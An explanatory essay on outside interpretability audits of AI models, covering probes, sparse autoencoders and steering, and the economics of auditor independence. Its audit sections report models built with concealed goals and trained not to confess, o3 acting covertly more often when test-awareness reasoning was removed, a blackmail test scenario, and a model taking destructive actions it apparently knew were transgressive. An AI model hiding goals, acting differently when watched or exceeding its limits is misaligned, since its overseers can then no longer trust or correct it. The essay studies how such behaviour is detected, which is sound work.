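# Third-party interpretability audits of AI models and the incentives that shape their findings

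## What an outside interpretability audit examines, and who depends on it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and some also let outside organisations test them. Most outside testers only send the model prompts and read its responses. An interpretability audit also draws conclusions from the model's internal workings. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The model uses these weights to process text in layers. Each layer produces another list of numbers, called activations, which feed into the next layer, and the last layer predicts the next word. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly, but it is hard to work out what the activations represent.

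An auditor is an outside body that examines a model, and the developer is the company that builds it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the auditor's job as checking a developer's safety claims and measuring its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Current auditors include the nonprofit METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Anthropic has begun to give METR employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other assessors in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

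Most of the people who rely on the auditor's report are outside the audited company. Brundage and colleagues name users, investors, insurers and policymakers. A firm or government agency without its own safety specialists can use a shared audit when deciding whether to adopt a model, and an insurer can offer better terms to a business that builds on an audited model.

### One question, from request to report

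Auditors might ask whether a model pursues a goal it conceals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models with problems of this kind and trained them all not to confess when asked. Some had secret geopolitical loyalties, and others leaned against AI regulation.

The developer usually starts the process by picking an auditor. The two sign a contract that settles which version of the model the auditor will see, for how long, through what interface, and who may publish what. Brundage and colleagues found that these contracts are typically custom, that outsiders rarely see the terms, and that developers can substantially influence timing, scope and publication. Auditors often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an auditor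 that specialises in AI deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The auditor starts by examining the model's behaviour. In a test scenario from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model is given information that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with compromising information about the engineer. A model with a hidden goal to protect would have a reason to try blackmail. If this model doesn't, it may have no such goal, or it may have internally identified the scenario as a test and would act differently in a real situation.

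Good evidence supports taking that second possibility seriously. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes a joint experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

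So the auditor searches the model's internals for a pattern of activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. It checks whether the pattern is present in the blackmail scenario, suppresses it and runs the scenario again. The auditor has a finding if the model now attempts blackmail, and otherwise has somewhat better grounds for clearing the model than after the first run.

The draft then goes to the developer, which may correct errors and ask for redactions. The published version may be a full report, a summary, or a paragraph in the system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. Buyers and insurers often act on a single sentence of that text.

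### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build a lie detector, an auditor collects replies already labelled as honest or false, records the model's activations for each one, and fits a function that turns activations into a score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, *s* = *w*·*a* + *b*, where *a* is the list of activations and the auditor chooses *w* and *b* so that lies score high.

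Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes (here, small neural networks) to detect lies by four language models with public weights. They measured success by the chance that a randomly drawn lie scores higher than a randomly drawn honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. The training lies came from models instructed to deceive, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned traces of the instruction. An auditor looking for a concealed goal has no labelled examples of it, because nobody has found it yet, and has to train probes on substitute examples and hope that the result carries over.

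Sparse autoencoders can be trained without labelled data. A single activation rarely stands for a single idea, so researchers train this second network to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set: *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers label after reading the passages that make it strong. If a feature is strong whenever the text flatters someone, and also when the model reviews a user's bad business plan, the auditor has reason to check whether the model is flattering the user. The label is still a researcher's interpretation of examples, and much of the output is noise. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 general questions through each model, took the 50 strongest features at every position in the text, and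 used another language model to discard the positions where those features had no common theme.

Some newer tools describe activations in words. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In the blackmail scenario, where the model had voiced no suspicion, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Similar descriptions appeared in 16% of a set of coding tests that tempted the model to do damage, and in less than 1% of the real conversations that Anthropic sampled. The descriptions can also be wrong. One wrongly attributed a phrase about a white jacket to a transcript. A reader can catch that error by checking the transcript, but can't check a description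 of the model's reasoning this way.

Probes and features show that a pattern accompanies a behaviour. To learn whether the pattern helps cause it, the auditor has to change the computation. In activation patching, the auditor runs the model on two prompts and copies activations from one run into the other. For example, the prompts might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, those activations carried the information about the place. In the audit, the two prompts might be the blackmail scenario with and without a detail that reveals it is a test.

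Steering changes a model's activations along a chosen direction, without copying activations from a second run. The auditor averages the activations for prompts of one kind, subtracts the average for prompts of an opposite kind, and adds or subtracts a multiple of the difference while the model runs. For example, subtracting the average for gloomy passages from the average for cheerful ones gives a direction that, when added, should make the model's replies more cheerful. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic steered two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, to suppress their internal representation of being tested, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Strong steering can also disrupt much else in the model, so the auditor needs to compare its effect on behaviour with that of equally strong steering in unrelated directions.

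### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the access the developer gives the auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This can prove that a flaw exists, for example through a single transcript of the model attempting blackmail, but it cannot prove that a flaw is absent. There are far too many possible inputs to try, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the cause. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access.

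White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights, activations and gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, which can restore abilities that earlier training had hidden. All the tools above need some or all of this access. Developers can instead give partial access, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box, for example by showing word probabilities but not activations. They also describe a compromise in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

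Examining a model's activations can give an auditor evidence that the model lacks a flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only provide examples of conversations in which it did not. But if no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the classifier. A classifier may fail because the information is missing or because it is in a form the classifier cannot detect, and a hurried auditor may not find out which.

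The third kind of access extends beyond the model to training data, code, documents, internal test results, and staff. With it, an auditor can learn why a model behaves as it does and whether the developer knew. If activations suggest a hidden loyalty, the training data may contain the documents that taught it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Casper and colleagues quote a related admission from Anthropic that its engineers could have helped METR find more in an early audit if they had known more about the audit's approach. Such help also gives the developer some influence over the audit.

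Earlier versions of the model also matter to an audit. Training produces a series of saved copies, called checkpoints, and outside evaluators have often seen only the last one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. An auditor who has seen only the final checkpoint cannot assess the risks during that period.

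Deeper access does not improve every audit. Goyal and colleagues found that it hardly helped in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, because that difference is a property of the outputs and the auditor mainly needs more of them. For lie detection, access to the layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, but each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it. In AuditBench, an automated auditor did best with black-box tools. The access an auditor should request therefore depends on the question. The case for seeing activations is strong when the audit is looking for a concealed goal, because the outputs themselves are under suspicion. Charnock and colleagues propose that the parties specify information and time alongside model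 access, in three levels that run from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

### Discovery, reporting and two kinds of error

An audit can miss a flaw that exists (a false clearance) or report one that doesn't (a false alarm). Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads to both, because auditors miss flaws they have no means of finding and overstate findings they have no time to retest.

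The usual yardstick comes from accounting. Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. For a model with a real flaw,

audit quality = P(auditor discovers the flaw) × P(auditor reports it, once discovered).

Suppose an auditor discovers half of all hidden goals and reports 80% of those. Its quality is then 0.4, and it wrongly clears 60 of every 100 flawed models. An auditor that discovers 80% and reports half has the same quality. Readers would see the same mix of reports from both, but better probes would help the first auditor most, while the second needs a better contract.

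The terms of an engagement can affect the chance of discovery or the chance of reporting. Money pays for computing time and skilled staff, which raises the chance of discovery, but the prospect of further fees from the same client, which DeAngelo went on to model, may lower the chance of reporting. Access mainly affects discovery, but Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill to get it, so an auditor that wants access again risks losing it by being blunt. Publication terms affect reporting most directly, since even a skilfully made finding is of no use to readers if the developer removes it as proprietary.

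Friendliness can have a similar effect without any clause in a contract. Chiodo describes auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff, and who then find it hard to criticise people they like. Auditor capture occurs when an auditor's judgement comes to serve the developer in this way, whether or not anyone intends it.

DeAngelo's measure of audit quality, the probability that an auditor finds a problem multiplied by the probability that it reports it, leaves out false alarms. An auditor that reported a hidden goal in every model it examined would score a perfect 1. This matters less in financial audits, because a client can usually rebut a mistaken charge with invoices and bank records. A developer has no such records to rebut a finding based on an activation pattern, and may delay a sound model unnecessarily. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to want a say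 over draft reports, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a change they request is a correction or pressure on the auditor.

### Why readers can rarely check the finding

When an auditor publishes a prompt that makes a released model misbehave, anyone with an account can try it. Readers can't as easily check a finding that Anthropic published in June 2026 about its model Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. To test the claim about awareness, a reader would need the weights, the transcripts, the tool that detected the apparent awareness, and the data researchers used to build and label that tool. The weights of such models are trade secrets, and their theft is a safety risk. Anthropic says that it cannot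 publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, and that it therefore has evaluators see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Publishing the raw results would help only a few specialists. Anthropic concedes that the outputs of sparse autoencoders are complex and that trained researchers must interpret them with care. A sceptic also cannot easily repeat the work on a smaller model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* lists what separates the largest deployed models from the simple ones that researchers usually study: more complicated architectures, long chains of reasoning, calls to outside tools, and size, up to a trillion parameters in Goodfire's own project. A method may therefore fail on a small public model but work on the large private one, or the reverse.

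Most readers can judge the finding only by who did the work, what access they had, how long they spent, and who could change the text. Even these details are often missing. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit details of the method, and that some do not name the outside evaluators.

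## Economic theory: why a paid auditor may not report what it finds

Most readers cannot repeat an interpretability audit, so they depend on the auditor's willingness to report what it found. Economists have studied that willingness mainly in audits of company accounts and in credit ratings, which grade how likely an investment is to default. In both markets, the examined party pays. Economists' models treat an auditor as a business that weighs the profit from keeping a client against what it would lose if a cover-up came to light. The models leave out auditors' consciences and professional pride, but they help show how much a given contract relies on both.

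### Low first fees and the profits that follow

Auditors often bid below cost for a new client, which accountants call low-balling. Regulators worried that an auditor who started at a loss would go easy on the client to keep the business. In 1981, Linda DeAngelo published a model of audit fees that explains why competing auditors bid so low and whether the low bid itself does any harm.

As Chu, Simunic and colleagues (2014), in *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets*, set it out, the model rests on two costs of changing auditors. A new auditor has to learn the client's business, which costs *K* in the first year on top of *A*, the normal yearly cost of the audit. The client bears a switching cost of its own, *S*, mostly in staff time. The auditor charges *F*₁ in the first year and *F* in every later year. With a yearly discount rate of *r*, a profit of *F* −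 *A* in every later year is worth (*F* − *A*)/*r* today, so the value of winning the client is

π = *F*₁ − (*A* + *K*) + (*F* − *A*)/*r*.

Equally good auditors compete for the client until π is zero, which gives the first fee:

*F*₁ = *A* + *K* − (*F* − *A*)/*r*.

After the first year, the incumbent can charge more than the audit costs, up to a limit. A client that stays pays *F* this year. A client that leaves pays a rival's first fee plus its own switching cost, and faces *F* again from the following year. The highest fee that keeps the client is therefore *F* = *F*₁ + *S*. Combining the two equations gives

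*F* = *A* + *r*(*K* + *S*)/(1 + *r*).

Suppose an audit costs 100 a year, learning the client's business costs another 40 in the first year, switching auditors costs the client 10, and the discount rate is 10%. The fee in each later year is 100 + 0.1 × 50/1.1, or about 104.5. The first year's fee is about 94.5 and the work costs 140, so the auditor loses about 45.5. It then earns about 4.5 a year more than its costs. Economists call this yearly profit a quasi-rent, because the auditor earns it only while it keeps the client. In the first year, these future profits are worth about 45.5 to the auditor, and it loses all of them if the client dismisses it.

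DeAngelo pointed out that the auditor's first-year loss of 45.5 is sunk by the time it has a finding to report, so only future gains and losses should affect its choice. An auditor that had charged the full 140 and expected the same later fees would have just as much to lose by offending the client. Future profit, not the first-year loss, threatens the auditor's independence, and the low bid is a sign that the profit exists.

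By the same reasoning, banning auditors from charging less than cost in the first year could make matters worse. If rivals must charge at least 140 for that year, switching would cost the client 150, so the incumbent can raise its own fee to 150. Its quasi-rent then rises from 4.5 to 50 a year, unless rivals get round the ban by offering free extras.

How strongly this applies depends on the size of *K* and *S*. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditors have much of a learning curve. The UK Competition Commission later gathered evidence from large companies in *Evidence on switching costs (and implications for barriers to entry)*. Several finance directors said that choosing a new auditor was fairly easy and that the time-consuming part was teaching it about the company. Ernst & Young's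 internal guidance advised staff that, if a client suggested a tender, they should point out how much time it would take. But most of the 33 large listed companies in the survey that had recently switched auditors saw no material change in internal costs. Many studies report that auditors discount their first-year fees, though Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2020), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, found significant bias in how researchers had tested for these discounts.

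### When the threat of dismissal works

An auditor's future profits from a client give the client leverage only if the client would benefit from dismissing the auditor. If a company has overstated its sales so plainly that any competent auditor would say so, firing the auditor achieves nothing, because the replacement will notice too. Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, argued that the danger to auditor independence arises mainly where competent auditors can disagree. The client can then hope that the next auditor will take a more favorable view.

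In DeAngelo's model, the incumbent auditor has already raised its fee to the point where the client is indifferent between paying 104.5 to stay and paying 94.5 plus 10 to leave. Even a small chance of a better report elsewhere would make the client prefer to leave, so the incumbent has to cut its fee or soften its findings. Disagreement between auditors can also discourage a client from switching. The Competition Commission included among the costs of switching the risk that a new auditor would reject an accounting treatment the old one had accepted.

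Auditors can easily disagree about interpretability findings because they have to interpret what a feature or a probe's score means. An auditor who reports that a model recognised it was being tested can expect the developer's researchers to offer another interpretation, and some of them will sincerely believe it.

Who can dismiss the auditor also matters. Lee and Gu (1998), in *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence*, modelled a company with an owner, a manager and an auditor, where the manager might pay the auditor to mislead the owner. They found that low-balling, combined with legal liability for the auditor, could be an efficient protection against such collusion. One possible explanation is that the first-year loss acts as a deposit that the auditor gets back only if it keeps the job. This gives the auditor a reason to please the manager if the manager decides on reappointment,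 but to tell the owner the truth if the owner decides.

### Opinion shopping among honest auditors

A client can obtain a flattering report without pressuring anyone. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) studied this in credit ratings. It attributed the inflation of ratings in the years before the 2008 crisis to investments becoming more complex, which made honest ratings of the same investment differ more. Payment by issuers, the firms that create and sell investments, could not by itself explain the inflation, because issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s and upgrades were more common than downgrades for most of that time.

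Suppose three agencies each give an investment a score equal to its true quality plus a random error drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the issuer publishes only the highest score. If the true quality is 50 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest score averages 51.7, a gain the issuer might not think worth the trouble. If the investment is harder to assess and the standard deviation is 10, the highest score averages 58.5. Investors then see a rating that is on average 8.5 points too high, even though every agency is honest and its errors average zero.

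The effect is larger when a report either clears a model or doesn't. If a model has a hidden flaw and each auditor has a 90% chance of finding it, one auditor wrongly clears the model 10% of the time, but a developer that hires three and publishes the most favorable report gets a false clearance 27% of the time. If the chance of finding the flaw is 60%, the figures are 40% and 78%. This assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent. Auditors who use the same tools will tend to miss the same flaws, which makes shopping for a favorable report less effective but also makes a second opinion less informative.

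Developers can reasonably want a second opinion, because the first auditor may have raised a false alarm. Commissioning several audits does readers no harm if they see all the reports. But a reader who sees one favourable report and doesn't know that two others exist will put too much trust in it.

### Reputation as a safeguard

Defenders of paid auditing usually reply that auditors depend on their reputations. DeAngelo made this argument herself, and it is why she expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein explain that an auditor who cheats for one client risks losing profits from its other clients if the cheating is discovered, so those profits act as a "collateral bond".

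A short calculation shows how much protection the bond gives. Let *V* be the auditor's expected future profit from the client that wants a finding buried, *W* its expected future profit from all its clients including that one, and *p* the chance that a cover-up becomes known. Assume that an honest report loses the client and that exposure loses every client. An honest auditor keeps *W* − *V*. An auditor that buries the finding can expect (1 − *p*)*W*. Honesty pays if

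*W* − *V* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which simplifies to *p* > *V*/*W*.

For honest reporting to be more profitable than hiding a bad finding, the chance of exposure has to exceed the client's share of the auditor's future profits. For an auditor with 40 equally valuable clients, a chance above 2.5% is enough. With four clients it has to exceed 25%, and with a single client even certain exposure only makes the auditor indifferent between reporting the finding and hiding it. Some clients will put up with an honest report, which lowers these thresholds, and some will stay with an auditor after a scandal, which raises them.

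Evidence from accounting suggests that auditors' concern for their reputation can outweigh their dependence on a client's fees. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how the local offices of audit firms treated their larger clients, on whose fees an office depends most. Among companies that might be in financial trouble, the larger ones were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive, which is the opposite of what dependence on fees would predict. Auditors had the most reason to be careful with these clients, because a large company's collapse is public and anyone can look up whether its auditor gave a warning.

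Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built the chance of exposure into their model. A rating agency posts a fee and then examines an investment, and the issuer pays only if it likes the rating enough to publish it. No issuer pays for a bad rating. An agency that privately concludes that the investment is bad must therefore give up either the fee or the truth. It inflates the rating if

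fee > *e* × *d* × *R*,

where *e* is the chance that its private conclusion is correct, *d* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* is the future profit it would lose if investors caught it lying. With *e* = 0.9, *d* = 0.2 and *R* = 100, the expected loss is 18. The agency gives an honest rating if the fee is 15, and inflates it if the fee is 20.

The fee an agency can charge depends partly on who reads the rating. In the model, some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest and others take ratings at face value. The trusting investors may be fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the investments turn out. When more investors are trusting, a good rating is worth more to the issuer, and the agency can earn more by inflating it. Bolton and colleagues conclude that inflation is most likely in booms, when many investors are trusting and few investments fail,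 and that agencies are more lenient with issuers that bring large or repeated business.

Companies without safety specialists of their own, which take a system card's account of an audit on trust, resemble the trusting investors.

The model also assumes that investors can tell, after a default, whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, which Bolton and colleagues call "somewhat extreme". Reputation works less well if failures are rare or slow to appear. If *d* in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the expected loss from lying falls from 18 to 1.8, and a much smaller fee is enough to buy a good rating. Reputation also has less effect on an agency with a short future. In a two-period version of the model, the agency always inflates its ratings in the second period because it has no later business to protect.

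These results suggest some changes to the contract. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers would pay before the analysis began, whatever the agency concluded. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings. The issuer can still keep a rating it dislikes unpublished, so Bolton and colleagues add a requirement to publish every rating an issuer has paid for. But an agency that has already been paid may not do the work well. If careful analysis is expensive and nobody can observe it, the agency saves the most money by issuing ratings no more accurate than a coin toss, and issuers who foresee this won't hire it. Someone therefore also has to check the agency's methods.

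### Whether more auditors would help

Economic theory gives only conditional support to competition among auditors as a remedy for biased or uninformative reports. The argument for competition comes from *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999), which showed that, in a class of markets, a sole certifier does best by revealing only whether quality passes a minimal standard.

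Suppose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, sellers know the quality of their own products, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. The certifier sets a bar so low that every product passes. Buyers assume an uncertified product has quality 0 and will pay nothing for it, while a certified product sells for the average, 50. Every seller is then willing to pay up to 50 for a certificate that gives buyers no new information. If the certifier published exact scores instead, sellers of poor products would stop paying. The most profitable single fee would be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so the certifier would earn 12.5 per seller, averaged over all sellers.

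*Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which gives products a pass or fail label, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A sentence in a system card saying that an outside auditor found no serious concerns gives readers about as much detail as such a label.

Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In Bolton and colleagues' model, however, one honest agency serves investors better than two, because an issuer with two ratings to choose from has more chances to publish only the favorable one. Two honest agencies still serve investors better than one that inflates its ratings.

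The disagreement comes from different assumptions. Lizzeri assumes that certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule. *The Credit Ratings Game* assumes that agencies make no such commitment, that their assessments contain errors, and that some investors draw no conclusion from a missing rating. Its assumptions are closer to AI auditing, where the parties negotiate publication case by case and outsiders may not know that an audit took place. Adding auditors to such a market could make published reports less reliable. Bolton and colleagues found that requiring issuers to buy ratings from both agencies improves the result, because issuers can't choose between the agencies and investors get the information from both.

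### A market with a handful of developers

Economists built these models for accounting and credit ratings, so applying them to AI audits is an inference. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so an auditor that specialises in them can have only a few clients. If it has four clients of equal value, the chance of exposure must be above 25% under the earlier calculation, ten times the threshold for an accounting firm with 40 clients.

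An auditor that withholds a finding may have little chance of being caught. Investors eventually learn whether a bond has defaulted, but a model's hidden goal might never become apparent to outsiders. If it did, the auditor could say that its tools had missed the goal, and nobody without access to its working notes could easily prove otherwise. Probes and feature labels are unreliable enough to make this excuse believable.

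An auditor can also lose more than its fees. A research organisation that can examine an unreleased model gets results to publish, a way to attract staff, and standing with governments and donors. The developer can withdraw all of this along with the contract. If this access is worth as much as the future profit in DeAngelo's example, the auditor has 91 at stake instead of 45.5. An auditor that refuses payment to protect its independence would still have 45.5 at stake, so rules that cover only fees would not reduce its dependence on access.

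Learning about a new client could also be expensive. An auditor may have to train probes and sparse autoencoders for a particular model, adapt its software to the developer's systems and get its staff through security checks. If *K* were 200 instead of 40, the incumbent's future profits would be worth about 191. But developers replace their models often. If the auditor has to rebuild its tools for each new model, it pays about as much as a rival would, and its advantage as the incumbent shrinks.

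In DeAngelo's model, the client has to hire an auditor. A developer that takes part voluntarily can dismiss its auditor without hiring another, so the auditor risks dismissal even for reporting a flaw that any competent rival would also report.

The market gives auditors some reason to be honest, because developers want outsiders to believe their safety claims, and a report from an auditor known to give in to clients does little to convince them. Simunic and Stein describe Dopuch and Simunic's earlier argument that managers choose a costly, credible auditor partly to signal their own honesty to investors. A developer has the same reason to hire a strict auditor if it is confident in its model, but not if it suspects a problem.

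A scarcity of qualified auditors could make them more or less willing to report what they find. Chu and colleagues found that US companies paid their existing auditors more where fewer local firms were large enough to take them on. Scarcity may likewise let an interpretability auditor insist on better terms from a developer that needs an audit. But it also makes the job more profitable, so the auditor has more to lose by displeasing the developer.

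An auditor can depend less on developers by finding other sources of income. Foundations, insurers and governments might pay for its work, and would have reason to stop if they learned that it had hidden a finding. If they provided half of the expected future profits of an auditor with four equal developer clients, each developer's share would fall from 25% to 12.5%. The chance of exposure needed to make honest reporting more profitable than hiding a finding would fall by the same amount.

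## Experiments on auditors: what changes when someone else chooses and pays them

Economic theory predicts that auditors report more honestly when the audited party cannot choose, pay or dismiss them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this prediction on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Psychologists have run smaller experiments on whether experts favour whoever hired them even when they mean to be accurate and gain nothing by doing so.

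### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to act on. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

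The experiment covered every eligible factory around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, the treatment group, and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
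- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They made these back-checks unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

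Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked control factories without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

In the control group, 56% of the back-check readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors reported compliance for a further 29%. In the treatment group, this excess was about 5%.

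The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, control auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks placed only 19% there. Clustering alone would not have proved fraud, since a factory might spend just enough on cleaning its emissions to comply, but the back-checks ruled that explanation out. The auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the back-checks found, probably because inventing a reading just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one. The new system reduced the clustering, but treatment auditors still placed 39% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

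Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often for treatment factories than for control factories. The result therefore cannot come from better auditors joining the new scheme or from a general improvement in the firms' finances.

Factories in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The cuts came from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty control factories account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

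### Which of the four changes did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some to fail alone. With only central payment or only back-checks, the factory would still choose its auditor, so auditors could still win work by being lenient. If fees rose without checks, auditors might just keep the extra money or return it to the factories as discounts.

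There is suggestive evidence on two of the parts, the bonus for accuracy and the back-checks. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus mattered, although the researchers did not randomise its timing and something else might have changed between the years. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate in control factories after a back-check there showed them that such checks were possible.

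The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that paying auditors from a central fund would work if AI developers still chose them. It lasted two years, so it also doesn't show how well the system works over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

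### Experts who learn which side hired them

The Gujarat auditors were mostly filing numbers they had reason to know were false. American prosecutors and defence lawyers hire psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is. These experts probably believe what they report, yet in records of real cases their opinions tend to favour the side that hired them. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* both point out that lawyers look for experts who they think will help. The records therefore cannot show whether being hired changes an expert's opinion.

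Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed that choice. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits on a 40-point scale and leaves a good deal to the clinician's judgement. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending and is more standardised.

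Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were unbiased. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports an average gap of about three points on the PCL-R. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R.

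UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, from Murrie's own university, notes that not every expert was biased, but the experts were poor judges of who was. After seeing how their scores compared, publicly employed experts thought private practitioners were more vulnerable to bias, older experts blamed younger ones, and new experts blamed experienced ones.

Later experiments have produced the effect less reliably. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe two earlier sets of experiments on judging witness credibility. Both used the same case materials and hiring letters, but only one produced a bias towards the hiring side. In their own experiment, 159 German psychologists and psychology students read an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse after receiving a hiring letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court.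 The groups' ratings of the witness's credibility did not differ significantly. However, when naming the most important evidence, those hired by the defence chose more evidence against the witness than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. This difference was small and barely statistically significant.

Bias could plausibly enter an interpretability audit through the auditor's choice of which features to report. An auditor may have hundreds of candidate features and room in the report for ten. A biased selection would affect what readers learn about the model, even if the audit's overall verdict is sound.

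Otzipka and Volbert also tested a remedy in which half the participants listed the evidence in a grid, marked each item as consistent or inconsistent with each of three explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The grid made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they chose. Perhaps this is because participants still had to make the same judgements, whereas scoring the Static-99R requires fewer. If so, a fixed scoring rule chosen before the audit starts should protect an interpretability finding better than a more orderly discussion of what the finding means.

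### Bias in people paid to be accurate

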